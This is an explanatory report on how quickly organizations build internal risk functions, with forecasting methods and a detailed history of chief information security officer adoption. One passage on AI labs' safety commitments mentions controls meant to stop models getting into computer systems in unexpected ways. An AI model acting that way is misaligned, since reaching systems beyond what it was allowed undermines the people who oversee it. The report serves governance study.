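# How quickly organizations build internal functions for a new technological risk

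## What a risk function is and why its speed matters

An internal risk function is one or more people inside an organization whose assigned job is to identify, limit and report one kind of risk. Examples include a bank's security team, a drug company's compliance department, and the office in a ministry that is responsible for the safety of its AI systems. Plenty of engineers worry about security, but a bank has a security function only once security is somebody's assigned job and that person is accountable for it.

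When a technology is new, most organizations have nobody in that position, and the work is divided among people who have other jobs. *The Emergence of Compliance* (2016), an article in the Harvard Law School magazine *The Practice*, describes how lawyers, accountants and human resources staff in American companies used to share compliance questions, and how companies only gradually gathered the work under one title. Information security and risk management went through a similar change, and AI is going through it now. Dates and surveys from the earlier cases make it possible to estimate how long the change takes.

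### A bank's security team

The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards* require the banks they cover to have a written security program to protect information such as customers' account details. Banks had until July 2001 to comply. A bank's board of directors, or a committee of the board, must approve the program and make specific people responsible for carrying it out. Those people list the ways a thief or a careless employee could get at the data, judge how likely and how damaging each would be, and choose controls to match, such as encryption, limits on who can open which files, background checks, and systems that detect break-ins.

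The guidelines call for outsiders, or staff independent of those who develop or maintain the program, to test the controls or at least review the tests. At least once a year, the bank reports to its board on the state of the program, including test results, breaches and what management did about them.

The security chief is usually a different person from the head of IT, and this is deliberate. According to VACB Community Banker (2016), a trade magazine for small banks, the US regulators' handbook put particular emphasis on keeping the two jobs separate. The head of IT has to keep systems running and deliver new ones on time, and a security fix can delay both, so one person doing both jobs would have to settle that conflict alone. According to one bank's annual filing, which appears in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, the head of IT reports to the chief executive, while the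 security chief reports to the chief regulatory officer and regularly to the board's audit committee. The committee also approves the hiring of outside firms to try to break into the bank's systems.

### Business, oversight and audit

Companies apply the same arrangement to risks of every kind. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, publishes the best-known version, the Three Lines Model. The business side (the "first line") makes and sells the products and manages the risks that come with them. Risk oversight (the "second line") supplies expertise, and it monitors and challenges the business side's work. Internal audit (the "third line") checks whether the other two are doing this properly and tells the board. US bank supervisors expect much the same. The OCC (2025), which supervises national banks, describes guidelines under which large banks should write down separate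 roles for front line units, independent risk management and internal audit.

Real organizations don't always separate these roles, and the IIA allows for that. For example, a security team that runs the firewalls and also enforces password rules for everyone else is doing some of the business side's work and some of risk oversight's. The IIA is stricter about independence. Because oversight staff take part in management's decisions, the IIA never considers them fully independent of management, even where a chief risk officer or chief compliance officer has a direct line to the board. Internal auditors must be fully independent of management. The board hires and fires their chief, and they may not vouch for work they were recently responsible for.

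In corporate governance, "internal audit" means a specific unit that evaluates the company's risk management and reports to the board. People often use the term more loosely for any check that a company's own staff carry out, as Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. An engineering team that tests its own model has not done an internal audit in the governance sense.

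The full arrangement is very common outside technology companies. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of whom said their organization followed the model. In a 2021 survey it also cites, of 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88% overall and 96% among financial institutions. The true shares are probably lower, because both surveys covered only organizations with an audit unit and the first left out people who had never heard of the model.

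Whether the arrangement reduces harm is much less clear. Schuett found no high-quality studies of the whole model, only some evidence that internal audit helps. For example, a survey of 37 heads of audit in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Critics add that oversight staff may see only what the business side chooses to show them, and that putting several people in charge leaves nobody really in charge. The number of companies with a risk function therefore cannot be used to estimate safety without further evidence.

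### The officers in charge

The chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive in charge of protecting an organization's computers and data. New York's rules for financial firms make the CISO responsible for "overseeing and implementing" the firm's cybersecurity program and enforcing its policy (quoted by the law firm Troutman, 2023). *From Humble Beginnings* (Vasquez, 2024) traces the post to 1995, when Citicorp appointed Steve Katz after a breach.

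A chief risk officer (CRO) oversees all of an organization's major risks, including the security risks that a chief information security officer (CISO) handles. At Al Rajhi Bank in Saudi Arabia, for example, the CRO heads a group that reports to the board on asset quality, liquidity, markets, fraud, technology and cybersecurity, according to the bank's *Risk Management* page.

The compliance officer is responsible for making sure the organization follows the law and its own rules, and investigates when it does not. This includes investigating colleagues, so the job needs some autonomy from other executives. The Practice reports that chief compliance officers often have their own budget and a direct line to the board or the chief executive. Unlike a company lawyer, who can stop at giving advice, the compliance officer has to make sure people act on it.

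The title of chief AI officer has spread rapidly in the past few years. The officer is responsible for an organization's use of AI, often for promoting it as much as for managing its risks. This makes the job hard to classify, because only the work of finding, limiting and reporting risks belongs to a risk function. An officer who also has a target for getting staff to use AI is partly running the business.

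### What an AI risk function does

In a company that uses AI, the function's work resembles the bank security team's. Its staff keep a list of the AI systems in use, including those that employees adopted without asking. They decide which data employees may paste into a chatbot, check whether a model that screens loan applications makes systematic errors, question suppliers, and report failures to management. The company bought most of these systems from suppliers, so it can refuse, restrict or disable them, but it can rarely change how they work inside.

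A company that develops AI creates the hazard itself, and much of the possible harm falls on people who are neither its customers nor its staff. Before the company releases a new model, its risk function has to find out what the model can do, such as whether it can help someone break into computers, and decide what safeguards it needs and who may have access. After release, the risk function has to watch for misuse. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, a 2023 paper, divides the work in the usual way: the department that builds and operates the AI system is the business side, a risk management department provides checks and balances, and internal audit verifies both.

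In Schuett's account of a research lab, the researcher leading a project would have the lowest level of responsibility for managing a risk, and a risk management team and the legal and compliance team would oversee that work. As of 2022, the risk teams at big technology companies dealt mostly with dangers to the company, such as lawsuits, and medium-sized labs usually had neither a risk team nor an internal audit team. Those labs did have technical safety, ethics and policy teams, but members of those teams rarely considered themselves responsible for risk management. This makes risk functions easy to miscount, because a lab can employ many safety researchers and still have nobody assigned to tell the board how dangerous the next model is.

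### Five stages of building

An organization acquires a risk function gradually, so more than one date can reasonably count as when it got one. It helps to split the process into five stages, each of which leaves a sign that an outsider can look for.

| Stage | Observable sign | What the sign leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A person is named | An announcement, or a name in the annual report | Whether the person has time for the job |
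| A mandate is written | A charter, or a policy that the board has approved | Whether anyone follows it |
| Staff and budget follow | A headcount or a budget line | Whether the staff have the right skills |
| Authority to stop or escalate is granted | A written right to halt a launch, or to go straight to the board | Whether anyone has dared to use it |
| The function is independently checked | An audit report | How much the auditor got to see |

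Bank security again provides examples. US bank examiners look for at least one information security officer whom management has designated as responsible and accountable, according to JD Supra's *FFIEC Offers Guidance on Information Security Exams* (the FFIEC is the council through which federal bank regulators agree on common standards). The Federal Reserve guidelines require a written program, which is an example of a mandate. For staff and budget, the current version of New York State's *Cybersecurity governance* (2017), a section of the state's rules for financial firms, requires the board to confirm that management has allocated sufficient resources to security.

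That New York section also shows how a firm can satisfy a rule at one stage and still have little in place at the next. Every firm it covers must designate a CISO, but the CISO may work for an outside supplier, so a firm can comply with a contract and one senior employee to supervise it. The CISO must promptly escalate significant security events to the board or senior officers, but the section gives the CISO no power to stop anything. Independent audits are compulsory only for larger firms. A summary by Big I New York (2024), an association of insurance agents, defines these as firms with over 2,000 employees and at least $20 million in revenue, and any firm with revenue over $1 billion.

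Organizations also do not always take the stages in order. In December 2026 the White House published deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By December 31, 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the controls are supposed to ensure, among other things, that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.

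Of the stages in the table, these voluntary commitments cover people, something like a mandate, and the beginnings of an independent check. None of them gives anyone the right to halt a launch, so the companies could meet every deadline and still skip the fourth stage. They could also fall short of the fifth, because they could hire auditors on time without receiving an audit report. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

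### Why a forecaster wants the speed

How much harm a technology does depends partly on whether the people managing its risk are in place before the risk grows. As a hypothetical example, suppose a technology causes one unit of harm in its first year and the harm doubles each year, for a total of 31 units over five years (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16). Suppose also that a working risk function halves the harm from the year it starts. A function that starts in the first year prevents 15.5 units, one that starts in the third prevents 14, and one that starts in the fifth prevents 8. The first two years of delay allow 1.5 more units of harm, and the next two allow 6 more. If the harm stayed level, every year of delay would add the same amount. Knowing how many years an organization took to build a risk function is therefore of little use without knowing how fast the risk grew.

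Timing matters for another reason with the most capable AI models. In the article on internal audit, Schuett argues that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, that it is difficult to prevent a model from causing harm once it is in use, and that such models can spread rapidly. If that is right, a developer cannot count on waiting until after the first bad breach to appoint someone, as Citicorp did. It would have to persuade its finance department to fund the function before there was any damage to justify the expense, which is difficult.

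Building a risk function faster is not always better. A company can name an officer in an afternoon, but in the arithmetic above, a function that changes nothing prevents no harm, however early it starts. Schuett concedes that even a real internal audit unit adds friction and that senior management can capture it. Speed still matters to a regulator deciding whether to require AI risk functions by law or wait for companies to build them on their own, because the regulator needs some estimate of how long the wait would be.

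Such an estimate requires knowing how fast organizations have built risk functions in the past, stage by stage, what speeds them up (laws, incidents, insurers, or the example of other companies), and whether AI is different. It may be different because a company in 2026 can often hand AI to a risk or security team it already has, as Schuett advised the big technology companies to do, whereas the first CISOs had to start from nothing. But Schuett also described the profession of AI risk management as still in its infancy in 2022, and a company that moves quickly may find few experienced people to hire.

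## Choosing what to count and calculating a speed

A forecaster has to make four choices before calculating a speed: which organizations to count, which stage of building to count, which start date to use, and which source to use. The forecaster then needs at least three readings of the adoption share, the percentage of those organizations that have the function at a given date. If any of the four choices changes between readings, the calculated speed may have little to do with how fast the organizations acted.

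### The four choices

The published share of companies with a security chief depends heavily on which companies are counted. Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023, public companies must describe in their annual reports who manages cybersecurity risk. In DLA Piper's *Updates to Form 10-K for fiscal year 2023* (2024), which covers reports filed by the end of January 2024, 62% of companies disclosed a CISO or similar officer who dealt only with information security. Board Cybersecurity, a website that tracks these reports, examined 2,710 of them in mid-March and found a CISO or chief security officer in 41%. Gibson Dunn's *Cybersecurity Overview* (2024) put the figure at 78% by November.

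The law firms and the website counted different companies, so their numbers don't form a series. If they did, a third of security chiefs would have disappeared within six weeks, and the title would then have become nearly twice as common. DLA Piper doesn't give its sample size, but its percentages fit a sample of about 13 companies. Board Cybersecurity's group included many small listed companies, and Gibson Dunn's consisted of 97 members of the S&P 100, an index of very large ones. The safest approach is to list the companies at the first count and follow the same ones afterward.

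The result also depends on which stage of adoption is counted. In Gibson Dunn's group, 99% of companies listed at least one management position responsible for cybersecurity risk, so the same reports give 99% for the duty and 78% for the title. The economist Zvi Griliches met a similar problem when he studied how American farmers adopted hybrid corn. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, so the share of farmers who had tried the seed rose well ahead of the share of acres planted with it. Similarly, more companies will have named an officer than will have given that officer staff.

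The first known case, such as Citicorp's appointment of Steve Katz in 1995, is an unreliable start date. People usually look for the first holder of a title only after the title has become common, and a more thorough search may turn up an earlier one. Griliches used the date when an area had planted 10% of its corn acreage with hybrid seed. The order in which areas reached 10% closely matched the order in which hybrids first clearly outyielded the old varieties there (a rank correlation of 0.93). Starting at 10% avoids disputes about who was first, but it leaves out the years between the arrival of a risk and the 10% mark. A regulator who wants the total time has to add those years separately.

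A forecaster should use at least three readings, all from the same source. A straight line always fits two points perfectly, so a forecaster with only two readings can't tell whether one is wrong.

### The adoption curve

New practices often spread along an S-shaped curve. A few organizations start, the number grows faster and faster until about half have the practice, and growth then slows as fewer organizations are left to join. Griliches found this pattern almost everywhere for hybrid corn, and also for farm machines such as combines and corn pickers. The standard version is the logistic curve, in which the adoption share p at time t (in years) is

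p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + kt))

The constant a sets how early the curve starts, and k sets how steep it is. The formula is easier to use after a rearrangement:

ln(p/(1−p)) = a + kt

The odds, p/(1−p), are the number of organizations with the function divided by the number without it. At 10% adoption, the odds are 1 to 9. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, rises by the same amount k every year, so plotting the log-odds over time turns the S-curve into a straight line with slope k.

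The log-odds are −2.197 at 10% and +2.197 at 90%, a distance of 4.394, so the 10-to-90 time is 4.394/k years. Some writers use other windows. Griliches, for example, scaled his slopes so that a value of 1 meant four years from 12% to 88%. For the same curve, that window gives a time about 9% shorter. Speeds based on different windows need converting before they can be compared.

In an invented example, a survey finds that 10% of insurers have an AI risk officer in 2022 and 30% have one in 2026. The log-odds rise from −2.197 to −0.847, an increase of 1.350 in four years, so k is 0.34 and the 10-to-90 time is about 13 years. If the trend holds, 90% of insurers will have one in 2035.

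Now suppose each survey was wrong by five percentage points.

| True share in 2022 | True share in 2026 | k | 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.34 | about 13 years |
| 15% | 25% | 0.16 | about 28 years |
| 5% | 35% | 0.58 | about 8 years |

Survey results are commonly off by five percentage points. Even with a perfectly random sample, a survey needs about 140 companies to get its margin of error down to five points when the true share is 10%, and about 320 when it is 30%. Chance alone would rarely push both surveys that far in opposite directions, but a change in the question or the sample easily could. A forecaster should therefore give a range, and 8 to 28 years is a fair one for two surveys this uncertain.

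A third reading helps check whether k was constant. If the survey had also found 18% in 2024, the three points would lie almost exactly on a line. If it had found 12% instead, k would have been 0.10 for the first two years and 0.57 for the next two. The 13-year figure would then describe neither period, and the forecaster should find out what happened in 2024.

### Following individual companies

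When the date on which each company created the function is available, a hazard model makes better use of it. The hazard rate for a year is

h = companies that create the function during the year / companies that lacked it at the start of the year

In another invented example, a researcher follows 100 companies for three years. Five create the function in the first year, 8 in the second and 10 in the third. The hazard rates are 5/100, 8/95 and 10/87, or 5%, 8.4% and 11.5%. The share still without the function is the product of each year's chance of not adopting, as in the University of Bristol's *Multilevel Discrete-Time Event History Analysis*. Here it is 0.95 × 0.916 × 0.885 = 0.77.

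Leaving out those 77 companies gives an average of 2.2 years for the 23 that acted, which is far too low an estimate of how long companies take. The hazard model includes all 100. *Panel Data and Multilevel Models for Categorical Outcomes* (Williams, 2018) describes a data layout in which each case gets one record per year, marked 0 if the event has not happened and 1 if it has, and the records stop after a 1. A company that did not adopt during the three years contributes three zeros. The 100 companies in the example have 282 records and 23 events, for an average hazard of 8.2% a year. At that rate, half the companies would have the function after about eight years, or sooner if the hazard kept rising.

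Companies that already had the function when the records began are harder to handle, because nobody knows how long they took to build it. One option is to drop them. Williams and a co-author faced the same problem in a study of how long schoolchildren's friendships last, where over half the friendships had begun before the first questionnaire. They ran the analysis with and without those friendships.

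A hazard model can also estimate what makes some companies quicker than others. In the yearly version, the researcher fits

ln(h/(1−h)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is a characteristic such as size, or whether a law applies to the company that year, and each β measures how much that characteristic raises or lowers the log-odds of adopting. Pagach and Warr (2008), in *The Characteristics of Firms that Hire Chief Risk Officers*, used a close relative, the Cox model. They matched 138 appointments from 1992 to 2005 with financial data on listed companies and found, among other things, that larger companies were likelier to hire. They preferred this to comparing companies only on the dates when somebody was hired, because that approach throws away all the periods when nobody was.

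The two methods are connected because the hazard rate on a logistic curve is about k times the adoption share. With k at 0.34, a company without the function has roughly a 3% chance per year of creating it when 10% of its peers have it, and closer to 30% when 90% do. Fitting the simple curve therefore means assuming that companies mostly copy each other.

### When the simple curve fails

A law breaks that assumption because it applies regardless of how many companies have already acted. The Bass model, a common extension of the logistic curve, adds a constant to the adoption rate, as *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) explains. The constant suits steady outside pressure but not the jump produced by a legal deadline. If a share went from 20% to 85% in the year a law took effect, the logistic formula would give a 10-to-90 time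 of 1.4 years, and using that figure for a country with no such law would be a serious mistake. It is better to calculate the speed from data before the deadline and report the jump separately. A hazard model can include the law as one of the x's.

The simple curve also assumes that everyone eventually adopts. By 1959 farmers were planting hybrid seed on nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas the share had levelled off at roughly 30% to 60%. Yields there were low and erratic, and hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land. Many small companies may similarly never find a chief risk officer worth the salary. If adoption levels off at a ceiling K, the left side of the formula becomes ln(p/(K−p)).

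Suppose the ceiling for the invented insurers is 50%. The same readings of 10% and 30% now give a k of 0.45, and adoption takes just under ten years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. But adoption levels off at half of all insurers, so it never reaches the 90% forecast for 2035.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, simulated thousands of adoption histories with a known ceiling, then tried to estimate it from the early part of each one. With only the first 5% of the curve visible, the typical estimate was about 40% of the true ceiling, and estimates stayed too low until 30% to 40% was visible. Estimates of k were roughly right throughout, which is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants a speed. But each simulated history had 50 data points, and Wagenvoort warns that k also becomes unreliable when data are sparse and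 noisy. A forecaster with three or four surveys should not try to estimate the ceiling from them. It is safer to choose a group in which nearly every member could plausibly have the function, such as large banks, or to repeat the calculation with several ceilings.

Wagenvoort also compiled 120 historical growth curves and found that growth tends to peak before the halfway point and then slow over a long period. Fitting his preferred curve to the readings of 10% and 30% gives about 14 years instead of 13. This difference is small compared with the effect of a five-point survey error.

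### Where the readings come from

No source counts exactly the right thing, and each tends to be wrong in its own way.

| Source | What it overcounts | What it undercounts |
|---|---|---|
| Executive surveys | Companies interested enough in the subject to answer; people who do the job on the side | Functions the respondent has never heard of |
| Company filings | Functions that exist mainly in the filing | Functions nobody has to disclose; private companies |
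| Job postings | Posts that a company advertises repeatedly | Internal promotions and work that a supplier does |
| Staff registers and organization charts | Titles with little work behind them | People with another title, or too junior to appear |

Companies can get into legal trouble for misleading statements in their filings. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) relies on this to separate real use of AI from hype, and finds that 11% of these large American companies had built AI deeply into their business processes in 2025. But a filing records what a company chose or had to disclose. EY (2024) found that 70% of Fortune 100 companies reported that their CISO informs the board about cyber risk, up from 9% in 2018. Between those years, the SEC's rule began requiring companies to describe how management reports to the board. Some of the increase must therefore come from companies whose CISOs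 had briefed the board for years before their filings mentioned it.

Job postings measure hiring, not how many people hold the job. The number of postings also depends on how much recruitment happens online. *Labour Insight™*, a guide from Lightcast, which sells such data, notes that its listings for Australia and New Zealand doubled between 2012 and 2019 without job openings necessarily doubling, and recommends using percentages. Percentages can still mislead when counting risk officers, because that count depends on how well postings represent occupations. In the OECD's *How well do online job postings match national sources*, postings matched official statistics considerably better by region than by occupation or industry.

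Organization charts can give low figures. The Official Board's *AI takes the lead* covers 45,000 companies with over $100 million in annual revenue and found 286 people with the title of chief AI officer in October 2025, or at most 0.6% of the companies. IBM's surveys of executives put the share far higher. The charts cover only people who report to the chief executive or one level below, and counting by title leaves out companies where the head of data does the same work.

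Pagach and Warr used press announcements, which have similar gaps. They searched a news database for words such as "appointed" next to a list of titles and kept each company's first hit. They acknowledge that a company's first announcement may not mark its first appointment, and that their search may have missed officers with unusual titles.

### Errors that change the speed

Some errors in measuring adoption don't affect the calculated speed. Suppose companies with a risk function are twice as likely to answer a survey as companies without one. That doubles the odds in every reading, so a true 10% appears as 18% and a true 30% as 46%. Both readings are far too high, but the log-odds rise by the same 0.69 each time, so k is still 0.34 and the curve only shifts about two years too early.

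The error distorts the calculated speed when it changes between readings. If the 2022 survey used a random sample and the 2026 survey let companies volunteer, the readings would be 10% and 46%, and the 10-to-90 time would drop from 13 years to under 9. A survey whose sample gradually shifted towards large companies would also show growth, even if no company changed anything. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, but the share was 37% among those with at least 250 employees.

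The Census Bureau's figures also provide an unusually clear example of how a change in wording can affect the calculated speed. The survey used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the bureau changed this to "any of its business functions", and the share jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, reports shares of 4.6% at the start of 2024 and 10% in September 2025 under the old wording. Those two readings imply a 10-to-90 time of about nine years. Using 17% as the last reading, without accounting for the new wording, would give between five and six years.

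When results for both wordings are available from about the same date, analysts can subtract the gap in log-odds (0.61 here) from later results. Using a correction from elsewhere is riskier. The St. Louis Fed used the relationship between narrow and broad questions in Europe to predict the result of a broader question in the United States. Its prediction was 34%, twice the result obtained with the new wording.

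A new title may also cover old work. Zorn (2003), in *Le triomphe du directeur financier*, followed 429 large American companies from 1963 to 2000. None had a chief financial officer before the late 1960s, 8% had one a decade later, and over 80% did by 2000. Taking the 8% as a 1978 figure gives a 10-to-90 time of about 25 years. Yet these companies already had someone looking after the money in 1963, usually a treasurer who kept the books and prepared the tax returns. Zorn argues that the new title brought real power over strategy, so 25 years is a reasonable estimate of how long that shift took, but not of how long companies took to start managing their finances. The best way to avoid this mistake with risk functions is to look for the duty under its older names before recording a starting share of zero.

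Hindsight also affects which histories a forecaster picks. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) lists missing data on unsuccessful products as a recurring weakness of forecasts by analogy. Chief information security officer, chief risk officer and compliance officer are all titles that caught on. Fewer surveys exist for titles that reached 10% of companies and then faded, and leaving those titles out makes past adoption look faster and more certain than it was. A fairer list would include every new risk title that had reached 10% by some fixed date, including those that later faded.

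## Chief information security officers, 1995 to today

Thirty years after a company first used the title of chief information security officer (CISO), about seven in ten of the largest American companies name one in their annual reports. Among all listed American companies, about four in ten name a CISO or a chief security officer. The figures from the years in between vary so much that estimates from the same survey of the time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% can be either 7 or 66 years.

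### The theft at Citicorp

In June 1994 the American bank Citicorp discovered that hackers had broken into the system its corporate customers used to move money between accounts. According to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, a profile of Steve Katz, a group around Vladimir Levin had made about $11 million in illegal transfers. The bank noticed quickly, warned the banks that had received the money, and lost only $400,000. Citicorp didn't tell the public, but the FBI wanted Britain to extradite Levin, which would reveal the theft, and the bank's board instructed the chief executive to find a security executive.

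Katz ran security at a rival bank, Morgan Guaranty. He agreed to talk to Citicorp mainly to find out what had happened and prevent it at Morgan, but after a few months he took the job. ISC2, a professional association for security specialists, quotes him recalling that the recruiter was already using the title chief information security officer, which was new. Histories of the job date the appointment to 1994 or 1995. SecurityWeek and ISC2 both say 1995; the theft was in 1994.

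Citicorp took between 6 and 18 months after discovering the theft to appoint Katz as chief information security officer. He first visited the bank's 20 biggest customers to explain what had gone wrong and then built a team of around 600 full-time and part-time staff.

Morgan had started much earlier, recruiting Katz in 1984 to set up and lead a new security department. While he was there, a demonstration of antivirus software found infected PCs at the bank. The next day, Katz asked the board for $400,000 to buy the software and got it. Morgan thus had a funded security department with a leader and access to the board, although nobody there held the title of chief information security officer. The year 1995 is a reasonable start date for the title, but large banks were managing the risk about a decade earlier.

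### PwC's survey

The longest series of figures comes from a yearly survey by the accounting firm PwC and two trade magazines, *CIO* and *CSO*. PwC dated the later editions a year ahead, so the 2016 edition contains answers from 2015.

| Survey taken | Companies with a CISO | Number of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 29% | 7,097 |
| 2009 | 44% | about 7,200 |
| 2011 | 45% | over 9,600 |
| 2013 | about 69% | over 9,600 |
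| 2015 | 54% | over 10,000 |
| 2017 | 52% | 9,500 |

The 2011 figure is from PwC's *Eye of the storm*, and the last two are from PwC's *Business Leaders Gaining on Cybersecurity Risks* (2015) and PwC's *Strengthening digital society against cyber shocks* (2017). For 2013, PwC's *Defending yesterday* gives shares by region, from 65% in North America to 75% in South America. Weighting the regions by their share of respondents gives about 69%.

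The log-odds method turns these shares into speeds, which depend heavily on the choice of years.

| Period | Rise in log-odds per year | 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2009 | 0.65 | about 7 years |
| 2009 to 2015 | 0.07 | about 66 years |
| 2008 to 2015 | 0.15 | about 29 years |
| 2008 to 2017 | 0.11 | about 41 years |

PwC found that 52% of companies had a CISO in 2017, whereas a forecast from only the first two surveys would have put the figure at 90% by 2013. Fitting a straight line to the log-odds of all six surveys gives about 43 years, but the points are so scattered that the usual 95% range runs from 16 years to no growth.

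The hazard rates look even stranger. For the share of companies with a CISO to rise from 29% to 44% in a year, 21% of those without one would have had to appoint one. The rate would then have been about 1% a year for two years, and about 25% a year from then until 2013. After that, companies would have had to start abolishing the post.

### Why the survey results jump

Estimates of how many companies had a security executive are confusing partly because some add the shares for two job titles, which counts companies with both officers twice. Nash (2008), in *The Global State of Information Security*, reported that 56% of companies employed a top-level security executive. That figure is the sum of the 29% with a CISO and the 27% with a chief security officer (CSO), whose job often includes guarding buildings and staff as well as data. A year later, *Survey: More Companies Hiring CSOs* (2009)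 put the share at 85%, the sum of 44% with a CISO and 41% with a CSO.

Many companies have both a CISO and a chief security officer (CSO). In 2011 PwC identified the 13% of respondents whose companies had the best security practices. Of these, 84% had a CISO and 75% had a CSO, so at least 59% had both. Among all respondents the shares were 45% and 40%, so the share with at least one of the two could have been anywhere from 45% to 85%.

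The published totals would give a very fast result. PwC's *New security survey shows organizations are strong on infrastructure* (2007) reported that the share of organizations with a CSO or CISO rose from 43% in 2006 to 60% in 2007. The rise from 43% in 2006 to 85% in 2009 implies a 10-to-90 time of about six and a half years. In the same series, the share fell from 60% to 56% in 2008, and India's share rose from 58% to 87% in a single year.

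The wording of the question about CISOs also changed, but this probably explains little of the drop from 69% to 54%. In 2011 and 2013 PwC reported how many companies employed a CISO. In 2015 it reported how many had one "in charge of the security program", which leaves out CISOs who advise but don't run the program. In 2017 it again reported how many companies employed a CISO, and the figure was 52%.

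The change in the mix of regions explains even less. North Americans made up 29% of respondents in 2011 and 36% in 2013, but applying the 2011 mix to the 2013 results changes the total by less than one point.

The most likely cause of the fall from 69% to 52% is a change in who answered. PwC and the magazines emailed their clients and readers, and whoever wanted to could take part. Readers of *CSO* magazine are presumably more likely than most people to work for a company with a security chief. A constant bias wouldn't have affected the measured speed of adoption, but this one probably changed from year to year. A real fall would have required about a quarter of the companies with a CISO to eliminate the post in four years, yet PwC reported that security budgets grew by 24% in 2015.

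If the fall came entirely from a change in who answered, companies without a CISO must have become about twice as likely to answer, relative to companies with one. A shift of about the same size in the other direction could produce the whole jump from 29% to 44%. The seven-year estimate could therefore be an artifact of the sample. PwC's stated margin of error of less than 1% doesn't rule this out, because it covers only chance variation in a random sample.

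Some of the 2009 increase was probably real. Nash reported that hiring a CISO was among respondents' top priorities for the following year, and in the 2009 survey 77% said the tangle of regulations and industry standards had added to the sense of urgency. But the published results don't show how many companies acted on this.

### Large American companies

Counts of large American companies are more consistent, although each covers a different group. *Corporate Boards Weak On Security, But Improving* (Schwartz, 2010) describes a Carnegie Mellon University survey of 66 directors and senior executives at Fortune 1000 companies, the thousand largest in the United States by revenue. More than half of the companies had no full-time CISO. With so few responses, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points even if the sample was random. The share of companies with a team from several departments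 managing security and privacy had risen from 17% to 65% in two years, which suggests that the sample changed here too.

By 2019, 62% of the Fortune 500 had a CISO, according to Help Net Security's *38% of the Fortune 500 do not have a CISO*. The security company Bitglass produced the figure from websites and other public information. It could easily have missed some CISOs, because only 4% of the companies that had one listed that person on their leadership page. Bitglass also had a commercial interest in finding that companies neglect security.

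Annual reports are a better source from 2024 on because of the SEC's disclosure rule. *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview*, by Handler, Lapitskaya and colleagues, also gives the 78% that Gibson Dunn found in 97 of the S&P 100. It reports that 14% of companies named a chief information officer among those responsible, and 4% a chief technology officer. Some of these companies may have the head of IT do the job and never appoint a CISO.

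The newest count is in CSO Online's *Cybersecurity trends in SEC filings* (2026), which covers the 200 largest S&P companies. The number with a CISO as the senior person responsible rose from 137 (68.5%) in 2024 to 142 (71%) in 2025. This implies a 10-to-90 time of 37 years, but a difference of five companies is too small to rely on. The researcher, Derek Dye, had two AI models read the filings, and when he had one of them settle their disagreements, between 10% and 30% of the entries changed, depending on the question. The models also had to give a single title for each company, so the 142 may leave out companies whose CISO works under a CSO.

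The counts from Dye's filings can't be used to extend PwC's series. In PwC's 2017 survey, 40% of respondents said their security chief reported to the chief executive, 27% said the board, and 24% said the chief information officer. In Dye's filings, security chiefs most often reported to the chief information officer. PwC surveyed companies around the world, and many were probably smaller companies, where more managers report directly to the chief executive.

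### All listed companies

The share is much lower among listed companies in general, at 41% in Board Cybersecurity's count from mid-March 2024. A smaller count in February, covering 373 reports, found 52%, according to MSSP Alert, a trade publication. The share was probably higher in February because large companies have earlier filing deadlines and so made up more of that sample.

The differences between industries are large.

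| Industry | Reports naming a CISO or CSO, early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Services, including many technology companies | 59% |
| Communications and energy | 52% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 51% |
| Construction | 35% |
| Retail | 34% |
| Manufacturing | 28% |
| Mining | 18% |

A company may have a CISO without mentioning one in its report because, as MSSP Alert points out, the SEC doesn't require companies to name the post. Haapamäki and Sihvonen, in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, analyzed 3,440 of these disclosures from 2024 and measured how long, repetitive and specific they were. The disclosures varied with company size and exposure to lawsuits, but not measurably with past security incidents or whether the company was in technology. The study suggests that some companies deliberately leave out details that could help an attacker. The 41% is therefore a minimum, and part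 of the gap between large and small companies may come from how they write their reports.

### What came with the title

PwC's surveys give a rough idea of how many companies had done more than appoint a security chief. PwC placed a company in the group with the best practices only if it had an overall security strategy, had a security chief who reported to top management, had reviewed within the past year how well its security measures worked, and understood the kinds of security events it had suffered. In 2011, 63% of respondents had a strategy, 54% had done a review and 45% had a CISO, but only 13% met all four conditions.

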